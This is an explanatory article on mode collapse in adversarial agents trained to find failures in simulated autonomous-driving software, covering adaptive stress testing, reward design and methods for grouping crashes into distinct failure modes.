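# Mode collapse and the diversity of failures found by adversarial driving agents

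## Adversarial driving agents, failures and failure modes

An adversarial driving agent is a simulated road user, usually a car or a pedestrian, that engineers train to make driving software fail. That software, called the tested driving policy, stays fixed while the adversary learns.

The method exists because good driving software rarely fails by itself. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) put a commercial trucking planner through 2,000 simulated runs in which random errors distorted the truck's estimate of where a nearby vehicle was. The truck never crashed. When a learning adversary picked the errors instead, the truck crashed in 94.6 percent of 300 runs, at a computing cost of about two cents per crash. (This adversary tampered with the truck's perception and did not steer the other vehicle. Many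 adversaries steer, and some do both.)

A high success rate may only mean that the adversary has found one way to cause a crash and uses it every time. Researchers call this mode collapse, and it leaves a tester with a long list of crashes and very little idea of what else is wrong with the software.

### Two cars, two pedestrians and a crosswalk

A scene in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem. Two cars drive along a single-lane road towards a crosswalk. The lead car starts 20 metres away at 11.1 metres per second, roughly 40 kilometres an hour. The second car starts 17 metres behind it, going slightly faster. Two pedestrians, six metres apart on opposite sides, walk towards each other at half a metre per second.

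The tested driving policy is the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula that keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from whatever is ahead. The adversary sets the pedestrians' accelerations and adds errors to the sensor readings of their positions and speeds, but it does not steer either car. A run is a failure, even without contact, if the lead car comes within half a metre of a pedestrian or the gap between the two cars shrinks below half a metre.

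This scene can go wrong in at least three ways. The lead car may brake too weakly and come too close to someone on the crosswalk. It may stop well short of the crosswalk, and a pedestrian may then walk into the car. Or the second car may follow too closely and hit the first.

Each of these is a failure mode, a group of failures that share a pattern of events or a cause under some stated rule for grouping. Each mode contains an unlimited number of runs, since the pedestrian can always set off a tenth of a second later or walk slightly faster. These small variations hardly matter to an engineer, but weak braking and close following are separate faults that need separate repairs. The failure in which the pedestrian walks into a stationary car is not valid, because the car could not have avoided it and there is nothing to repair.

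### How the adversary learns

The simulator advances the scene in short steps. At each step, the tested driving policy sets the car's acceleration, the adversary sets its own actions, and the simulator moves all the agents and checks for a failure. Each run, called an episode, ends at a failure or a time limit.

A policy is a rule that turns what an agent observes into its next action. The adversary's policy is usually a neural network, and it normally outputs a spread of possible actions. In Koren, Alsaif and colleagues' *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), which used a simpler crosswalk with one car, the network outputs the centre of a bell curve over pedestrian accelerations and sensor errors, and the program draws the action at random from that curve. A reward is a number that scores each step, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward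 over an episode. Reinforcement learning finds such a policy by trial and error.

The most common way to train the agent is the policy gradient. The program plays a batch of episodes, works out which actions led to a higher total reward than expected, and adjusts the network to make those actions more probable and the ones that did worse less probable. Suppose a pedestrian in an early episode speeds up just as the lead car arrives, and the car comes too close. The update makes that burst of speed slightly more probable. The next batch contains more of these bursts, more of them end in failure, and after enough rounds the pedestrian may speed up nearly every time.

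A program's random draws depend on its random seed, the number that starts its random-number generator. Reusing a seed reproduces the same sequence of draws, so a tester can replay a crash exactly. A tester who wants a fresh attempt changes the seed and trains the agent again. The agent then starts from different network weights and has different early successes.

The adversary's behavior then depends on its reward. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) train an adversary for cars on a simulated highway. It earns 1 if only the tested car crashes, 0.5 if both crash, −1 if it alone crashes, and 0 otherwise. Ramming the tested car therefore still earns a higher reward than driving past it.

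In *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi (2019) trained one adversarial car purely to make a rule-based car fail. Both cars failed in 98 percent of episodes because the adversary drove into the rule-based car. Wachi then added a personal reward for keeping to the road and arriving quickly, and changed how training credited and sampled the rare failures. The adversary's failure rate fell to 2.8 percent, while the rule-based car still failed in 78.1 percent of episodes. In one of those episodes, the rule-based car hit a rock without the adversary hitting anything.

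### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) restrains the adversary by searching for the most likely failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) used it to search simulated aircraft encounters for near mid-air collisions that ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system then under development at the US Federal Aviation Administration, would fail to prevent. The same reasoning applies to roads. An oncoming car can always swerve into your lane at the last moment, so a tester learns little from finding that a failure is possible. It is more useful to know which failures are probable, and that requires a model of how the surroundings normally behave, such as how sharply pedestrians tend to accelerate and how large sensor errors tend to be.

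Write s for the state of the simulation at a given step and x for the disturbance that the adversary picks there, such as a pedestrian's acceleration. The search is then:

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(xₙ | sₙ), subject to the run ending in a failure.

The probability of the whole chain of disturbances is the product of the probabilities of the individual disturbances. To turn this into a reinforcement-learning problem, Lee and colleagues use a reward with three cases. At each step before the run ends, the reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, which is close to zero for a likely disturbance and strongly negative for an unlikely one. If the run ends in a failure, the adversary receives a fixed bonus, which may be zero. If the run ends without a failure, the adversary receives a penalty that grows with the distance by which it missed.

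The reward uses a logarithm because reinforcement learning adds rewards, and adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose two three-step runs both end in a failure. In the first, the pedestrian takes an action with probability 0.9 at every step, and the rewards sum to about −0.3. The second is the same except that the last action is a sudden lunge with probability 0.01, and the rewards sum to about −4.8. Training therefore favours the first, more ordinary-looking run.

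The penalty for ending without a failure has to be large enough that even a bizarre failure scores higher than a near miss. In the one-car crosswalk study, the penalty was 10,000 plus 1,000 for every metre between car and pedestrian, while collisions scored between −1.7 and −161. (That study replaced the probability with a related measure of how far an action lies from the average pedestrian's.) The distance term matters mostly early on, before the adversary has caused any crashes, because it signals whether the adversary is getting closer to one.

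In two of the three starting arrangements, the pedestrian turned towards the car, and the collision was the pedestrian's fault. In the third, the pedestrian started further from the road and kept walking. The car hit them because it ignored anyone who had not yet stepped off the kerb, which is a real defect with an obvious remedy.

*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives two reasons for finding the most likely failure. It exposes a failure mode that engineers can then fix, and its likelihood is an upper bound on the likelihood of any other failure. I would give the upper bound only a little weight.

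The most likely failure is a single run, and many less likely runs can add up to a larger risk. The search may also miss the most likely failure. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer warn that adaptive stress testing (AST) is prone to local convergence, which means it can settle on a failure that is likelier than its close variants and miss an even likelier one elsewhere.

### Mode collapse

The term "mode collapse" comes from generative adversarial networks, as Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) recount in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. In these systems, one neural network, the generator, produces samples such as images, and a second network tries to tell them from real ones. A mode is a peak in a probability distribution, where the data are dense. Researchers noticed that a generator would often cover only a few of the peaks. For example, a generator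 trained on handwritten digits might produce convincing 1s and 7s but no other digits. Sinha and colleagues describe a similar problem in reinforcement learning. When several courses of action earn nearly the same reward, the trained policy still concentrates on a few of them.

For an adversarial driving agent, mode collapse is the concentration of its output on one or a few failure modes when others exist. If the tested driving policy had only one weakness, an adversary that found it every time would be working correctly, but its crashes would look the same as those of a collapsed adversary. Diagnosing collapse therefore requires evidence, from outside the adversary's own results, that other failures exist. Corso and colleagues had such evidence at the crosswalk, where standard AST found only pedestrians walking into a stopped car, and a search with a modified reward then found the other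 two failure modes in the same scene. They ran this experiment with tree search, which builds a branching record of the action sequences it has tried, so mode collapse is not limited to neural networks.

A thousand copies of one crash reveal at most one fault. In the crosswalk example they might reveal none, since the stopped car did nothing wrong and the second car's habit of following too closely would go unreported. A raw count of failures doesn't show this repetition. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) describes 1,000 runs of DriveFuzz, a fuzzer, which is a program that generates many varied test inputs and keeps the ones that cause trouble. Of the 169 runs that failed, 150 involved a red-light violation and only 23 involved a collision, though some runs fell into more than one category.

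A testing method can find more crashes but fewer kinds of crash. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzers and plain random testing on a driving agent in the CARLA simulator. The most productive fuzzer found an average of 291 distinct crashes in 12 hours, against 157 for random testing. Crashes counted as distinct if they differed only in starting state or trajectory. When Kang and colleagues clustered the crashes by trajectory, the fuzzer's fell into two groups and those from random testing into about six.

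People use "mode collapse" for at least three situations, which call for different responses. In the narrowest, a single trained adversary keeps producing the same kind of failure. Warner and colleagues report this for the truck, where all the failures from AST followed one similar pattern. But their cluster analysis of 300 of those failures separated the injected errors into three groups, so whether this case counts as mode collapse depends on how finely one groups the failures.

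Training more adversaries with different seeds may not add variety, because separate training runs can find the same failures. In *AED*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained an existing multi-car adversary three times with different seeds and the same handwritten reward. They sorted the crashes for which the tested car was responsible into left-lane-change, right-lane-change and rear-end collisions. Together, the three trained adversaries typically produced only one or two of these types. The score used gives little credit to rare types, so a low score can mean that some types were rare rather than absent. In one highway set-up, the adversary caused left-lane-change crashes in 34 percent of runs, right-lane-change crashes in 40 percent and rear-end crashes in 2 percent.

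In the broadest case, different search methods all find the same failures, and the evidence for this is mixed. Kang and colleagues found almost no overlap between the starting conditions from which their six methods produced crashes, which suggests that the methods explore different parts of the search space. They also trained warning systems to recognise an approaching crash from the 25 steps before it. A system trained on one method's crashes usually recognised another method's with more than 95 percent accuracy, and Kang and colleagues infer that the crashes have behaviour in common.

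That second result comes from a two-legged walking robot, and it supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to. The warning system only had to distinguish crashes from normal walking. A robot about to fall may look much the same in its final steps whatever tripped it, just as a car half a metre from a pedestrian looks much the same whether it braked too late or never detected the pedestrian.

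## Why a trained adversary keeps finding the same failure

An adversary can settle on one kind of crash for at least six reasons. These causes often act together but need different remedies, so only training for longer or only adding randomness may change nothing.

### The reward pays nothing for variety

Take an adversary with just two options. Crash A pays 1.0 and crash B pays 0.9. The adversary holds a preference score for each, z(A) and z(B), and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax rule:

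p(A) = e^z(A) / (e^z(A) + e^z(B)), and likewise for B.

If the adversary picks each crash half the time, its expected reward is 0.95. Picking A more often raises the expected reward, which reaches its maximum of 1.0 when the adversary picks A every time.

The policy gradient moves each score in proportion to how much a small increase in it would raise the expected reward. For A this is p(A) times the difference between A's reward and the current average, which works out at p(A) × p(B) × 0.1. For B it is the same number with a minus sign. The gap between the two scores therefore widens at a rate of

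2 × p(A) × p(B) × 0.1.

A's share grows at a rate of 0.05 per unit of training time when the odds are even, and about 0.002 when they are 99 to 1 in A's favor. The growth slows but never reverses. Better exploration would not help, because the calculation assumes that the exact reward for each crash is known.

Sinha and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of outcomes. They argue that the odds grow exponentially, which overstates the speed in the two-crash case. The factor p(A) × p(B) shrinks as A gains, so the odds end up growing roughly in proportion to training time, though the adversary still converges on A.

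The adversary can also come to favor A over B when both crashes have the same reward. Suppose each crash gets a reward of 1 and a run without a crash gets 0, and the adversary currently produces A in 40 percent of runs, B in 20 percent and no crash in the rest. Both crashes beat the average reward of 0.6 by the same margin, but the update multiplies that margin by each crash's probability, so A's score rises twice as fast as B's. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that when one of several equally good options becomes more likely than the others early on, the ratio of its probability to theirs keeps growing, provided that some worse option exists. Sinha and colleagues saw the effect on a grid with four equally rewarding peaks, where a standard policy-gradient method put most of its probability on one.

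The usual defence is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the choice random, scaled by a temperature T. The best policy then gives each option a probability proportional to e^(reward/T). Since A's reward is 0.1 higher than B's, the odds of A against B are e^(0.1/T), which is about 73 to 27 at T = 0.1 and about 22,000 to 1 at T = 0.01. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the general formula and concludes that such a bonus prevents mode collapse, since every option keeps some probability. That is true in theory, but at T = 0.01 a tester would have to watch about 22,000 crashes to see B once.

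Raising the temperature also makes harmless runs more likely, and there are far more of them than crashes. If the example also included 100,000 distinct harmless runs, each with a reward of 0, about 77 percent of all runs would end without a crash at T = 0.1, the temperature that gave a reasonable split between A and B.

A more direct remedy is to reduce the reward for a crash as it becomes more common. Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's reward by its current frequency, which would bring the two crashes to about 53 and 47 percent. This cut the distance from the intended distribution by roughly 90 percent on their four-peak grid, but by only about 30 percent on a larger grid with sixteen peaks.

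### A search for the most likely failure returns one answer

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable path to a failure. Suppose the best path to crash A has a log-likelihood of −10 and the best path to crash B has −12. A path's probability is e raised to its log-likelihood, so the path to A is e², or about 7.4, times as probable as the path to B. The path to B still has about 12 percent of their combined probability, but a perfect search returns only A, and more computing time makes that result more certain.

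B may even be the greater danger. If ten paths lead to B, each as probable as its best one, and only one path leads to A, then B accounts for about 58 percent of their combined probability.

According to *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023), the main drawback of methods that look for a failure rather than the whole range of failures is that they tend to converge on one example, such as the most extreme or the most likely.

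A search built to find a failure quickly can also keep finding the same one. If a car crashes in 10 percent of runs from one starting condition and 9 percent from another, a tester who wants the first crash in as few runs as possible should use the 10 percent start every time, as Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. They did not do this in practice, because a learned estimate of the crash rate can be wrong. Their program drew a fresh batch of starting conditions each time and ran the one that looked riskiest. For a simulated racing car, it typically needed 198 times fewer episodes than random testing to find a first crash, but that figure does not measure how varied the failures were.

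If the search is working properly, new seeds will not bring B back. B does not maximize the objective, so the tester has to change it. For instance, if the reward is the log-likelihood plus an entropy bonus over whole runs with T = 1, the best policy produces A and B at a ratio of 7.4 to 1, in proportion to their real probabilities. Sampling the failure distribution is based on this idea.

### A bell curve has only one peak

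In Koren and colleagues' crosswalk study, the network's bell curve over actions can shift from one situation to the next, but its width stays the same. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian who speeds up at the kerb and one who hesitates, but safely passes one who keeps a steady pace. A narrow curve can cover either speeding up or hesitating, but not both. A curve wide enough to cover both puts much of its probability on the harmless pace in between.

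The way training measures the mismatch between the policy and its target determines which of these it favors. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions q and p is the sum over all options of q × log(q/p). In reverse KL, q is the policy and p is the target, so the sum weights each mismatch by how often the policy makes that choice. The penalty is large for doing something the target makes rare and small for leaving out something the target makes common. Forward KL swaps the roles, so it penalizes omissions.

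Suppose the target gives speeding up and hesitating 49.5 percent each, and a steady pace 1 percent. The two measures then rank a narrow and a wide policy in opposite orders:

| Policy (speed up / steady / hesitate) | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow: 98% / 1% / 1% | 0.63 | 1.59 |
| Wide: 33% / 33% / 33% | 0.91 | 0.36 |

Lower is better, so reverse KL selects the narrow policy, which almost never hesitates.

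Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus minimises reverse KL to the distribution from the two-crash example, where probabilities are proportional to e^(reward/T). *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of variety in language models to this objective. That explanation is incomplete, because a policy with two peaks could match the target exactly and score zero on both measures. Reverse KL drops a failure only when the policy cannot represent both or when training stops short of the best fit. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also notes that the usual intuition about reverse KL assumes a single-peaked policy.

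In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) find that coverage depends mainly on the strength of the regularisation (the bonus or penalty that constrains the policy) and the scale of the rewards. If T is too low, the target itself has one dominant peak, and a policy that fits it perfectly will look collapsed.

Switching to forward KL brings back the problem of the wide curve. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a deliberately limited text generator that chose each symbol based only on the previous one. After ordinary training, 99.6 percent of its outputs were valid, but they had little variety. The best forward-KL fit among generators with the same limit came much closer to the target distribution, but only 43 percent of its outputs were valid. For a driving adversary, an invalid output would be a run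 without a crash.

The policy's single bell curve is probably a weaker cause in driving than the one-step example suggests, because a run has many steps and the network sees the situation at each one. If a small random push early on puts the pedestrian slightly ahead or behind, the network can respond to each position with a different curve, and the runs can split into two kinds of crash. The single peak matters most when one action decides which failure occurs. In that case, the tester can give the policy several peaks or train several adversaries.

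### Distance rewards favour the nearest crash

The distance term in Koren and colleagues' penalty counts only the closest pedestrian. Suppose a run ends with one pedestrian 1 metre from the car and another 6 metres away. At 1,000 points a metre, moving the nearer pedestrian half a metre closer cuts the penalty by 500 points. Moving the farther one to within 2 metres doesn't change the penalty, even if a crash with that pedestrian would expose a more serious fault.

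In the scene with two cars and two pedestrians, Corso and colleagues define the distance term as the gap between car and pedestrian, so a run in which the second car nearly hits the first gets no credit for the near miss. With their modified reward, which kept the same term, the search still found a crash between the two cars. The term can therefore bias the search away from a crash without preventing the search from finding it.

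Removing the distance term can leave the adversary with no guidance. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020) explains that an adversary rewarded for likely actions may learn to take only those and never cause a failure. Go-Explore, an algorithm that returns to promising earlier situations and explores from there, found crosswalk failures without a distance term in scenarios where other reinforcement-learning methods found none. The tester could also keep the term but write a separate version for each kind of failure, such as one that measures the gap between the two cars.

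### The starting conditions leave other failures out of reach

The tester normally fixes everyone's starting position. The kerb defect in Koren and colleagues' car showed up only when the pedestrian started 4 metres from the middle of the car's lane instead of 2. A tester who had tried only the 2-metre start would have found a crash but missed the defect.

Many newer methods start from recordings of real traffic and bend the path of a vehicle already in the scene. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) compares two of them, CAT and SEAL, with a method that inserts a new vehicle, and finds that they can produce a collision only from recordings that meet particular conditions. For example, they cannot produce a cut-in crash if no car in the recording is in a position to cut in. *Adv-BMT* (2025) reports that CAT, SEAL and a third method, STRIVE,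 generate nearly the same adversarial path each time they run on a given scene. Both papers promote rival methods, but the limitation follows from how the methods they criticize are designed.

An entropy bonus or a better policy cannot help the adversary find a failure that no sequence of allowed actions leads to. To find such failures, the tester has to vary the starting positions, speeds and road layouts. Drawing these at random is safer than letting the adversary choose them, since Uesato and colleagues' argument implies that an adversary rewarded for frequent crashes would pick the start that produces the most crashes and keep using it.

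### Early successes dominate the training data

The two-crash calculation used exact averages, but real training learns from samples. If crash B happens in 1 of every 1,000 early runs, a batch of 100 runs has about a 90 percent chance of containing none. Such a batch can strengthen only A, which makes B even rarer in the next one. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that self-reinforcing updates of this kind, when based on samples, eventually settle on a single option unless something keeps the policy near its starting point.

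A neural network can also lose the ability to learn from later evidence. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to run. They let one learner update its networks 100,000 times on its first 100 data points, then resumed normal training. The learner had still not recovered after nearly a million further steps. In a second experiment, they gave a fresh network the stored experience of a learner that was failing from too many updates. The fresh network learned quickly, so the data had been good enough to learn from.

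Their remedy is to reset part or all of the network at intervals and keep the stored experience. This raised scores on the robot tasks and on Atari games, but they did not measure variety. If nearly all of an adversary's stored runs end in crash A, the reset network may learn A again from those runs.

*PCASim* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies resets to driving. It reinitialises the adversary and changes the simulator's seeds every 5,000 steps to keep the adversary from settling too early. The adversary caused collisions in 71 percent of runs, against 63 percent for an earlier method, but the paper does not report what the resets contributed or whether the crashes became more varied.

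The same stagnation can occur without reinforcement learning. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) describes a language model that placed two cars around a tested car. It made one car's cut-in sharper until the tested car had to brake, then kept proposing much the same near miss. It had no feedback from the simulator showing that it had stopped making progress.

### Checks that expose collapse

The easiest check is to run the trained adversary many times and sort the failures. Corso and colleagues sampled 1,000 runs from an adversary trained on a one-pedestrian version of their crosswalk scenario. The car had behaved properly in most of the collisions but was at fault in a small number, which a tester who looked at only one typical run would have missed.

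The runs must keep the adversary's randomness switched on. Always taking its most probable action turns a 55-to-45 preference into 100 to 0.

If every sampled failure is of the same kind, the adversary is narrow, at least from those starting conditions. A larger sample puts a tighter limit on how common any unseen failure could be. A failure that makes up a share p of the runs has a chance of (1 − p)^N of not appearing in N runs, so if crash B doesn't appear in 1,000 runs, its share is unlikely to be above about 0.3 percent. B may still be possible, though. In the example with T = 0.01, B exists, but 1,000 runs would miss it 96 percent of the time.

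Retraining the adversary with new random seeds shows how much the result depended on chance. If some seeds lead to A and others to B, then more than one failure exists, and chance early in training determines which one each adversary learns. More training runs will then add variety, though perhaps slowly. If one run in five leads to B, a tester needs 14 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it.

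If every seed leads to the same failure, chance is probably not the reason. That failure may earn the most reward, the starting conditions may allow no others, or no others may exist. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that the search has found every failure. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* repeated its experiment with eight randomly generated starting models, and all eight collapsed.

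The most informative check is to stop paying for the known failure and train again. Corso and colleagues did this in the one-pedestrian scene by counting a collision only if the car had broken a set of formal rules about safe distances and proper braking. The standard adversary had typically walked the pedestrian into the side of a passing car. The retrained one used sensor errors to make the car drive into a pedestrian who had stepped out in front of it. (They also replaced the distance term with a measure of how long the car had misbehaved, so the new rule for counting failures may not deserve all the credit.)

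A new failure at this point proves that the earlier adversary had missed at least one. If nothing new turns up, either the driving policy has only one weakness and there was no collapse to fix, or the search is too weak to find the next one. Planting a second fault, for example by making the car follow others too closely, helps to distinguish these explanations. If the search finds the planted fault, its failure to find others of similar difficulty is some evidence that they don't exist, but if it misses the planted fault, that failure is very little evidence.

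The check also depends on how the tester describes the failure to exclude. If the description is too narrow, the adversary can collect its reward again with a trivial variation on the same crash. If it is too broad, it may rule out crash B along with A.

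## Deciding when two crashes are the same failure

A tester needs a rule for when two crashes are the same failure before they can exclude known failures, count failure modes or judge how complete a search was. No two runs match exactly, so any rule means ignoring some differences. Usually, the tester first discards invalid failures and removes near-duplicates, then chooses a descriptor (the list of features by which to compare failures) and a way to measure the distance between descriptors. The tester then groups failures that lie close together and watches recordings from each group to check whether the grouping makes sense.

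*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) carries out all six steps on a simulated highway. Its choices show how much each one affects the final count.

### The Dynasto search

The two driving policies tested are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning in HighwayEnv, a simple two-dimensional simulator. One trained alongside a single ordinary car and the other among four defensive drivers. In the tests, each shares a two-lane road with one adversary, which at every step can change lanes in either direction, speed up, slow down or carry on.

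The search has a budget of 4,000 evaluations. The first 3,000 train the adversary, with both cars starting at 25 metres per second and within a narrow range of positions. For the remaining 1,000, a genetic algorithm, which combines and alters the best candidates so far to make new ones, varies the starting positions, lanes, headings and speeds. The adversary then replays its actions from a crash during training, while the tested driving policy responds to the new situation.

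### Discarding invalid failures

Humeniuk and colleagues write their validity rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing when things happen in a recording. They use four of the 24 dangerous highway situations in ISO 34502, an international standard for testing automated vehicles. In all four, the other car starts the manoeuvre.

A crash is invalid if, at any point before it, the adversary cut in too close, braked in front of the tested car when too close, or accelerated behind the tested car in the same lane. For two cars in the same lane, "too close" means closer than

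(v² − u²) / 10 + 0.2v + 5 metres,

where v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car in front, in metres per second. The first term allows for the difference in braking distance when both cars brake at 5 metres per second squared. The second is the distance covered in a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, and the third is a fixed margin. At 25 metres per second each, the cars need 10 metres between them. If the car behind is doing 29 and the one in front 20, they need about 55.

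Ten metres is very little at 90 kilometres an hour. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (Reimann, Bray and colleagues, 2024) sets its safe distance to match a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in kilometres an hour, which gives 45 metres. A car that cuts in 20 metres ahead is therefore safe by the shorter distance but dangerous by the longer one. The shorter distance is defensible for software that reacts in a fifth of a second, but it means that some of Dynasto's valid failures are crashes a human driver could not have avoided.

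The third rule is stricter than it needs to be. As written, it excludes any run in which the adversary ever sped up behind the tested car, even if the adversary then overtook, left plenty of room and braked gently.

Another approach is to check whether a good driver would have avoided the crash. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) put three models of a careful driver into the same encounters. The model from a United Nations regulation avoided 88.7 percent of the crashes, a Japanese model avoided 79.7 percent, and one based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of safe-distance formulas, avoided 97.1 percent. All three avoided 73.8 percent, and none avoided 2.2 percent. Whether the remaining 24 percent count as valid depends on which model the tester picks.

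Simpler rules assign fault based only on the moment of contact. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), the tested car is not at fault if it is standing still, and it is at fault if it drives into something ahead. This correctly removes the crosswalk run in which a pedestrian walks into a stopped car, but it keeps a run in which the adversary swerves in one metre ahead, even though no driver could have stopped.

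A filter can remove a large part of a small collection of failures. Warner and colleagues also trained a generative model to produce failures of their truck, and it caused nine collisions in 300 runs. The truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid four of them, and the researchers attributed the other five to the planner.

### Removing near-duplicates

Many of the remaining crashes are trivial variations on each other. To find these duplicates, Humeniuk and colleagues take the last eight steps before each collision and record the relative positions and speeds of the two cars, three numbers per step, so each crash becomes a list of 24 numbers. They count two crashes as duplicates if the straight-line distance between their lists is below a threshold, which they set using about 100 scenarios they had already judged similar or distinct.

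This test ignores everything before the last eight steps, though a run can last 40. Suppose the adversary cuts in front of the tested car early in one run and starts ahead of it in another. In both runs, the adversary later brakes and the tested car hits it. If the endings match, the test removes one of the runs before anyone can notice that they began differently.

With a threshold, the number of distinct failures can also depend on the order in which a program reads the crashes. Suppose three crashes lie on a line, each 0.8 units from the next, and the threshold is 1. A program that starts with the first crash discards the second as a duplicate but keeps the third, which is 1.6 units from the first, so it counts two failures. A program that starts with the middle crash discards both of the others and counts one.

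### Describing a run as a sequence of events

For grouping, Humeniuk and colleagues switch to a descriptor that covers the whole run. Two cut-ins with slightly different sideways positions look different as lists of coordinates, although an engineer would call them the same thing. They therefore give each time step a code for what happened in it:

| Code | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | None of the events below |
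| 1 | Tested car changes lane into the adversary beside it |
| 2 | Tested car cuts in ahead of the adversary |
| 3 | Tested car leaves the lane ahead of the adversary |
| 4 | Adversary changes lane into the tested car beside it |
| 5 | Adversary leaves the lane ahead of the tested car |
| 6 | Adversary cuts in ahead of the tested car |
| 7 | Adversary slows down ahead, in the same lane |
| 8 | Adversary slows down ahead, in the other lane |
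| 999 | Collision |

They compare two sequences by edit distance (also called Levenshtein distance), the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Take these two short runs, in both of which the adversary cuts in and then brakes:

First run: 0, 6, 0, 7, 999

Second run: 6, 0, 7, 7, 999

The edit distance between the two runs is 2. Deleting the opening 0 from the first run leaves 6, 0, 7, 999, and inserting another 7 before the collision gives the second run. The sequences have the same length, so a single edit would have to be a substitution, but they differ in three places.

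Swapping one code for another counts the same whatever their values, so changing a 7 to an 8 matters as much as changing it to a 1. This is sensible, since the numbers are only labels.

However, edit distance counts waiting time. If the adversary in the first run waits three steps longer before cutting in, the sequence becomes 0, 0, 0, 0, 6, 0, 7, 999, which is 3 edits away from the original even though the same things happen in the same order. The sequences 0, 0, 0, 7, 999 and 0, 0, 0, 1, 999 are only 1 edit apart, but they involve separate faults. In the first, the tested car hits a braking car, and in the second, it changes lane into a car beside it.

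A tester could reduce this problem by deleting the zeros and repeated codes before comparing. Both versions of the cut-in would then become 6, 7, 999. But a car that brakes immediately after cutting in would look the same as one that brakes five seconds later, and the tested driving policy may handle the two very differently.

Another flaw in Dynasto is that it records simultaneous events as the sum of their codes, so opposite manoeuvres can look identical. An adversary that brakes while cutting in gets 6 + 7 = 13, and one that brakes while leaving the lane can get 5 + 8 = 13. A separate symbol for each combination would fix this.

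Even a simple event like a cut-in must be defined before a program can detect it. Reimann and colleagues compared four ways of detecting dangerous or close cut-ins in the same drone recordings of German highways. The four methods found 144, 1,017, 7,219 and 9,364 cut-ins.

### Grouping the crashes

Humeniuk and colleagues next build a graph in which each crash is a point linked to its most similar neighbours. A link between crashes at edit distance d has weight 1/(1 + d), so the weight is 1 for identical sequences and one third for the two short runs above.

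The Leiden algorithm then divides the graph into groups with many links inside them and few between them. *From Louvain to Leiden* (Traag, Waltman and van Eck, 2018) introduces it as a replacement for an older method that could put points in the same group when no path inside the group connected them. The paper proves that Leiden's groups are always connected, but a connected group can still contain two failure modes.

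The tester does not specify how many groups Leiden should find, but the result still depends on the number of neighbours per crash. Humeniuk and colleagues chose that number using about 100 scenarios labelled in seven groups, then adjusted the distance measure until Leiden's groups matched the labels. If the labels had divided the same scenarios into 15 groups, Leiden would probably find more groups among new crashes too. Some methods set the number of groups explicitly. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026), for example, sets it to 20 when sorting real crash reports.

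Leiden can also merge small groups that are clearly separate. In Dynasto it maximises a score called modularity:

Q = sum over groups of [ l/L − (d/2L)² ],

where L is the number of links in the whole graph, l is the number inside the group, and d is the number of link ends attached to the group's members. The first term is the share of links inside the group, and the second is the share that chance would put there.

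*Resolution limit in community detection*, by Fortunato and Barthélemy, gives a simple example of how this goes wrong. Its network has 30 groups of five points. Every point is linked to the other four in its group, and the groups are joined in a ring by one link between neighbouring groups. Keeping the 30 groups separate gives a modularity of 0.876, but merging them into 15 pairs gives 0.888, so a program that maximises modularity returns 15 groups, even though the original 30 are easy to see in a picture of the network.

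The problem affects groups with fewer than roughly √(L/2) internal links, where L is the total number of links in the graph. If 200 crashes were each linked to ten neighbours, the graph would have between 1,000 and 2,000 links, and the limit would be between 22 and 32. Six crashes can have at most 15 links between them. Two rare failure modes with six crashes each could therefore be merged into one group, and rare modes are the ones a tester is most likely to have missed already.

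Humeniuk and colleagues prefer Leiden partly because it puts every crash in a group, whereas density-based methods leave many outliers to inspect by hand. Grouping every crash saves work, but an outlier may be the only example of a new failure.

### Checking the groups by eye

The last step is to watch the recordings. Humeniuk and colleagues found that the tested cars changed lane without enough room, failed to brake for a slowing car, and cut in so close that the car behind hit them. In some runs the tested car copied the adversary's lane change and ran into its side. Only the second policy showed a pattern of moving to avoid the adversary and then changing lane into it.

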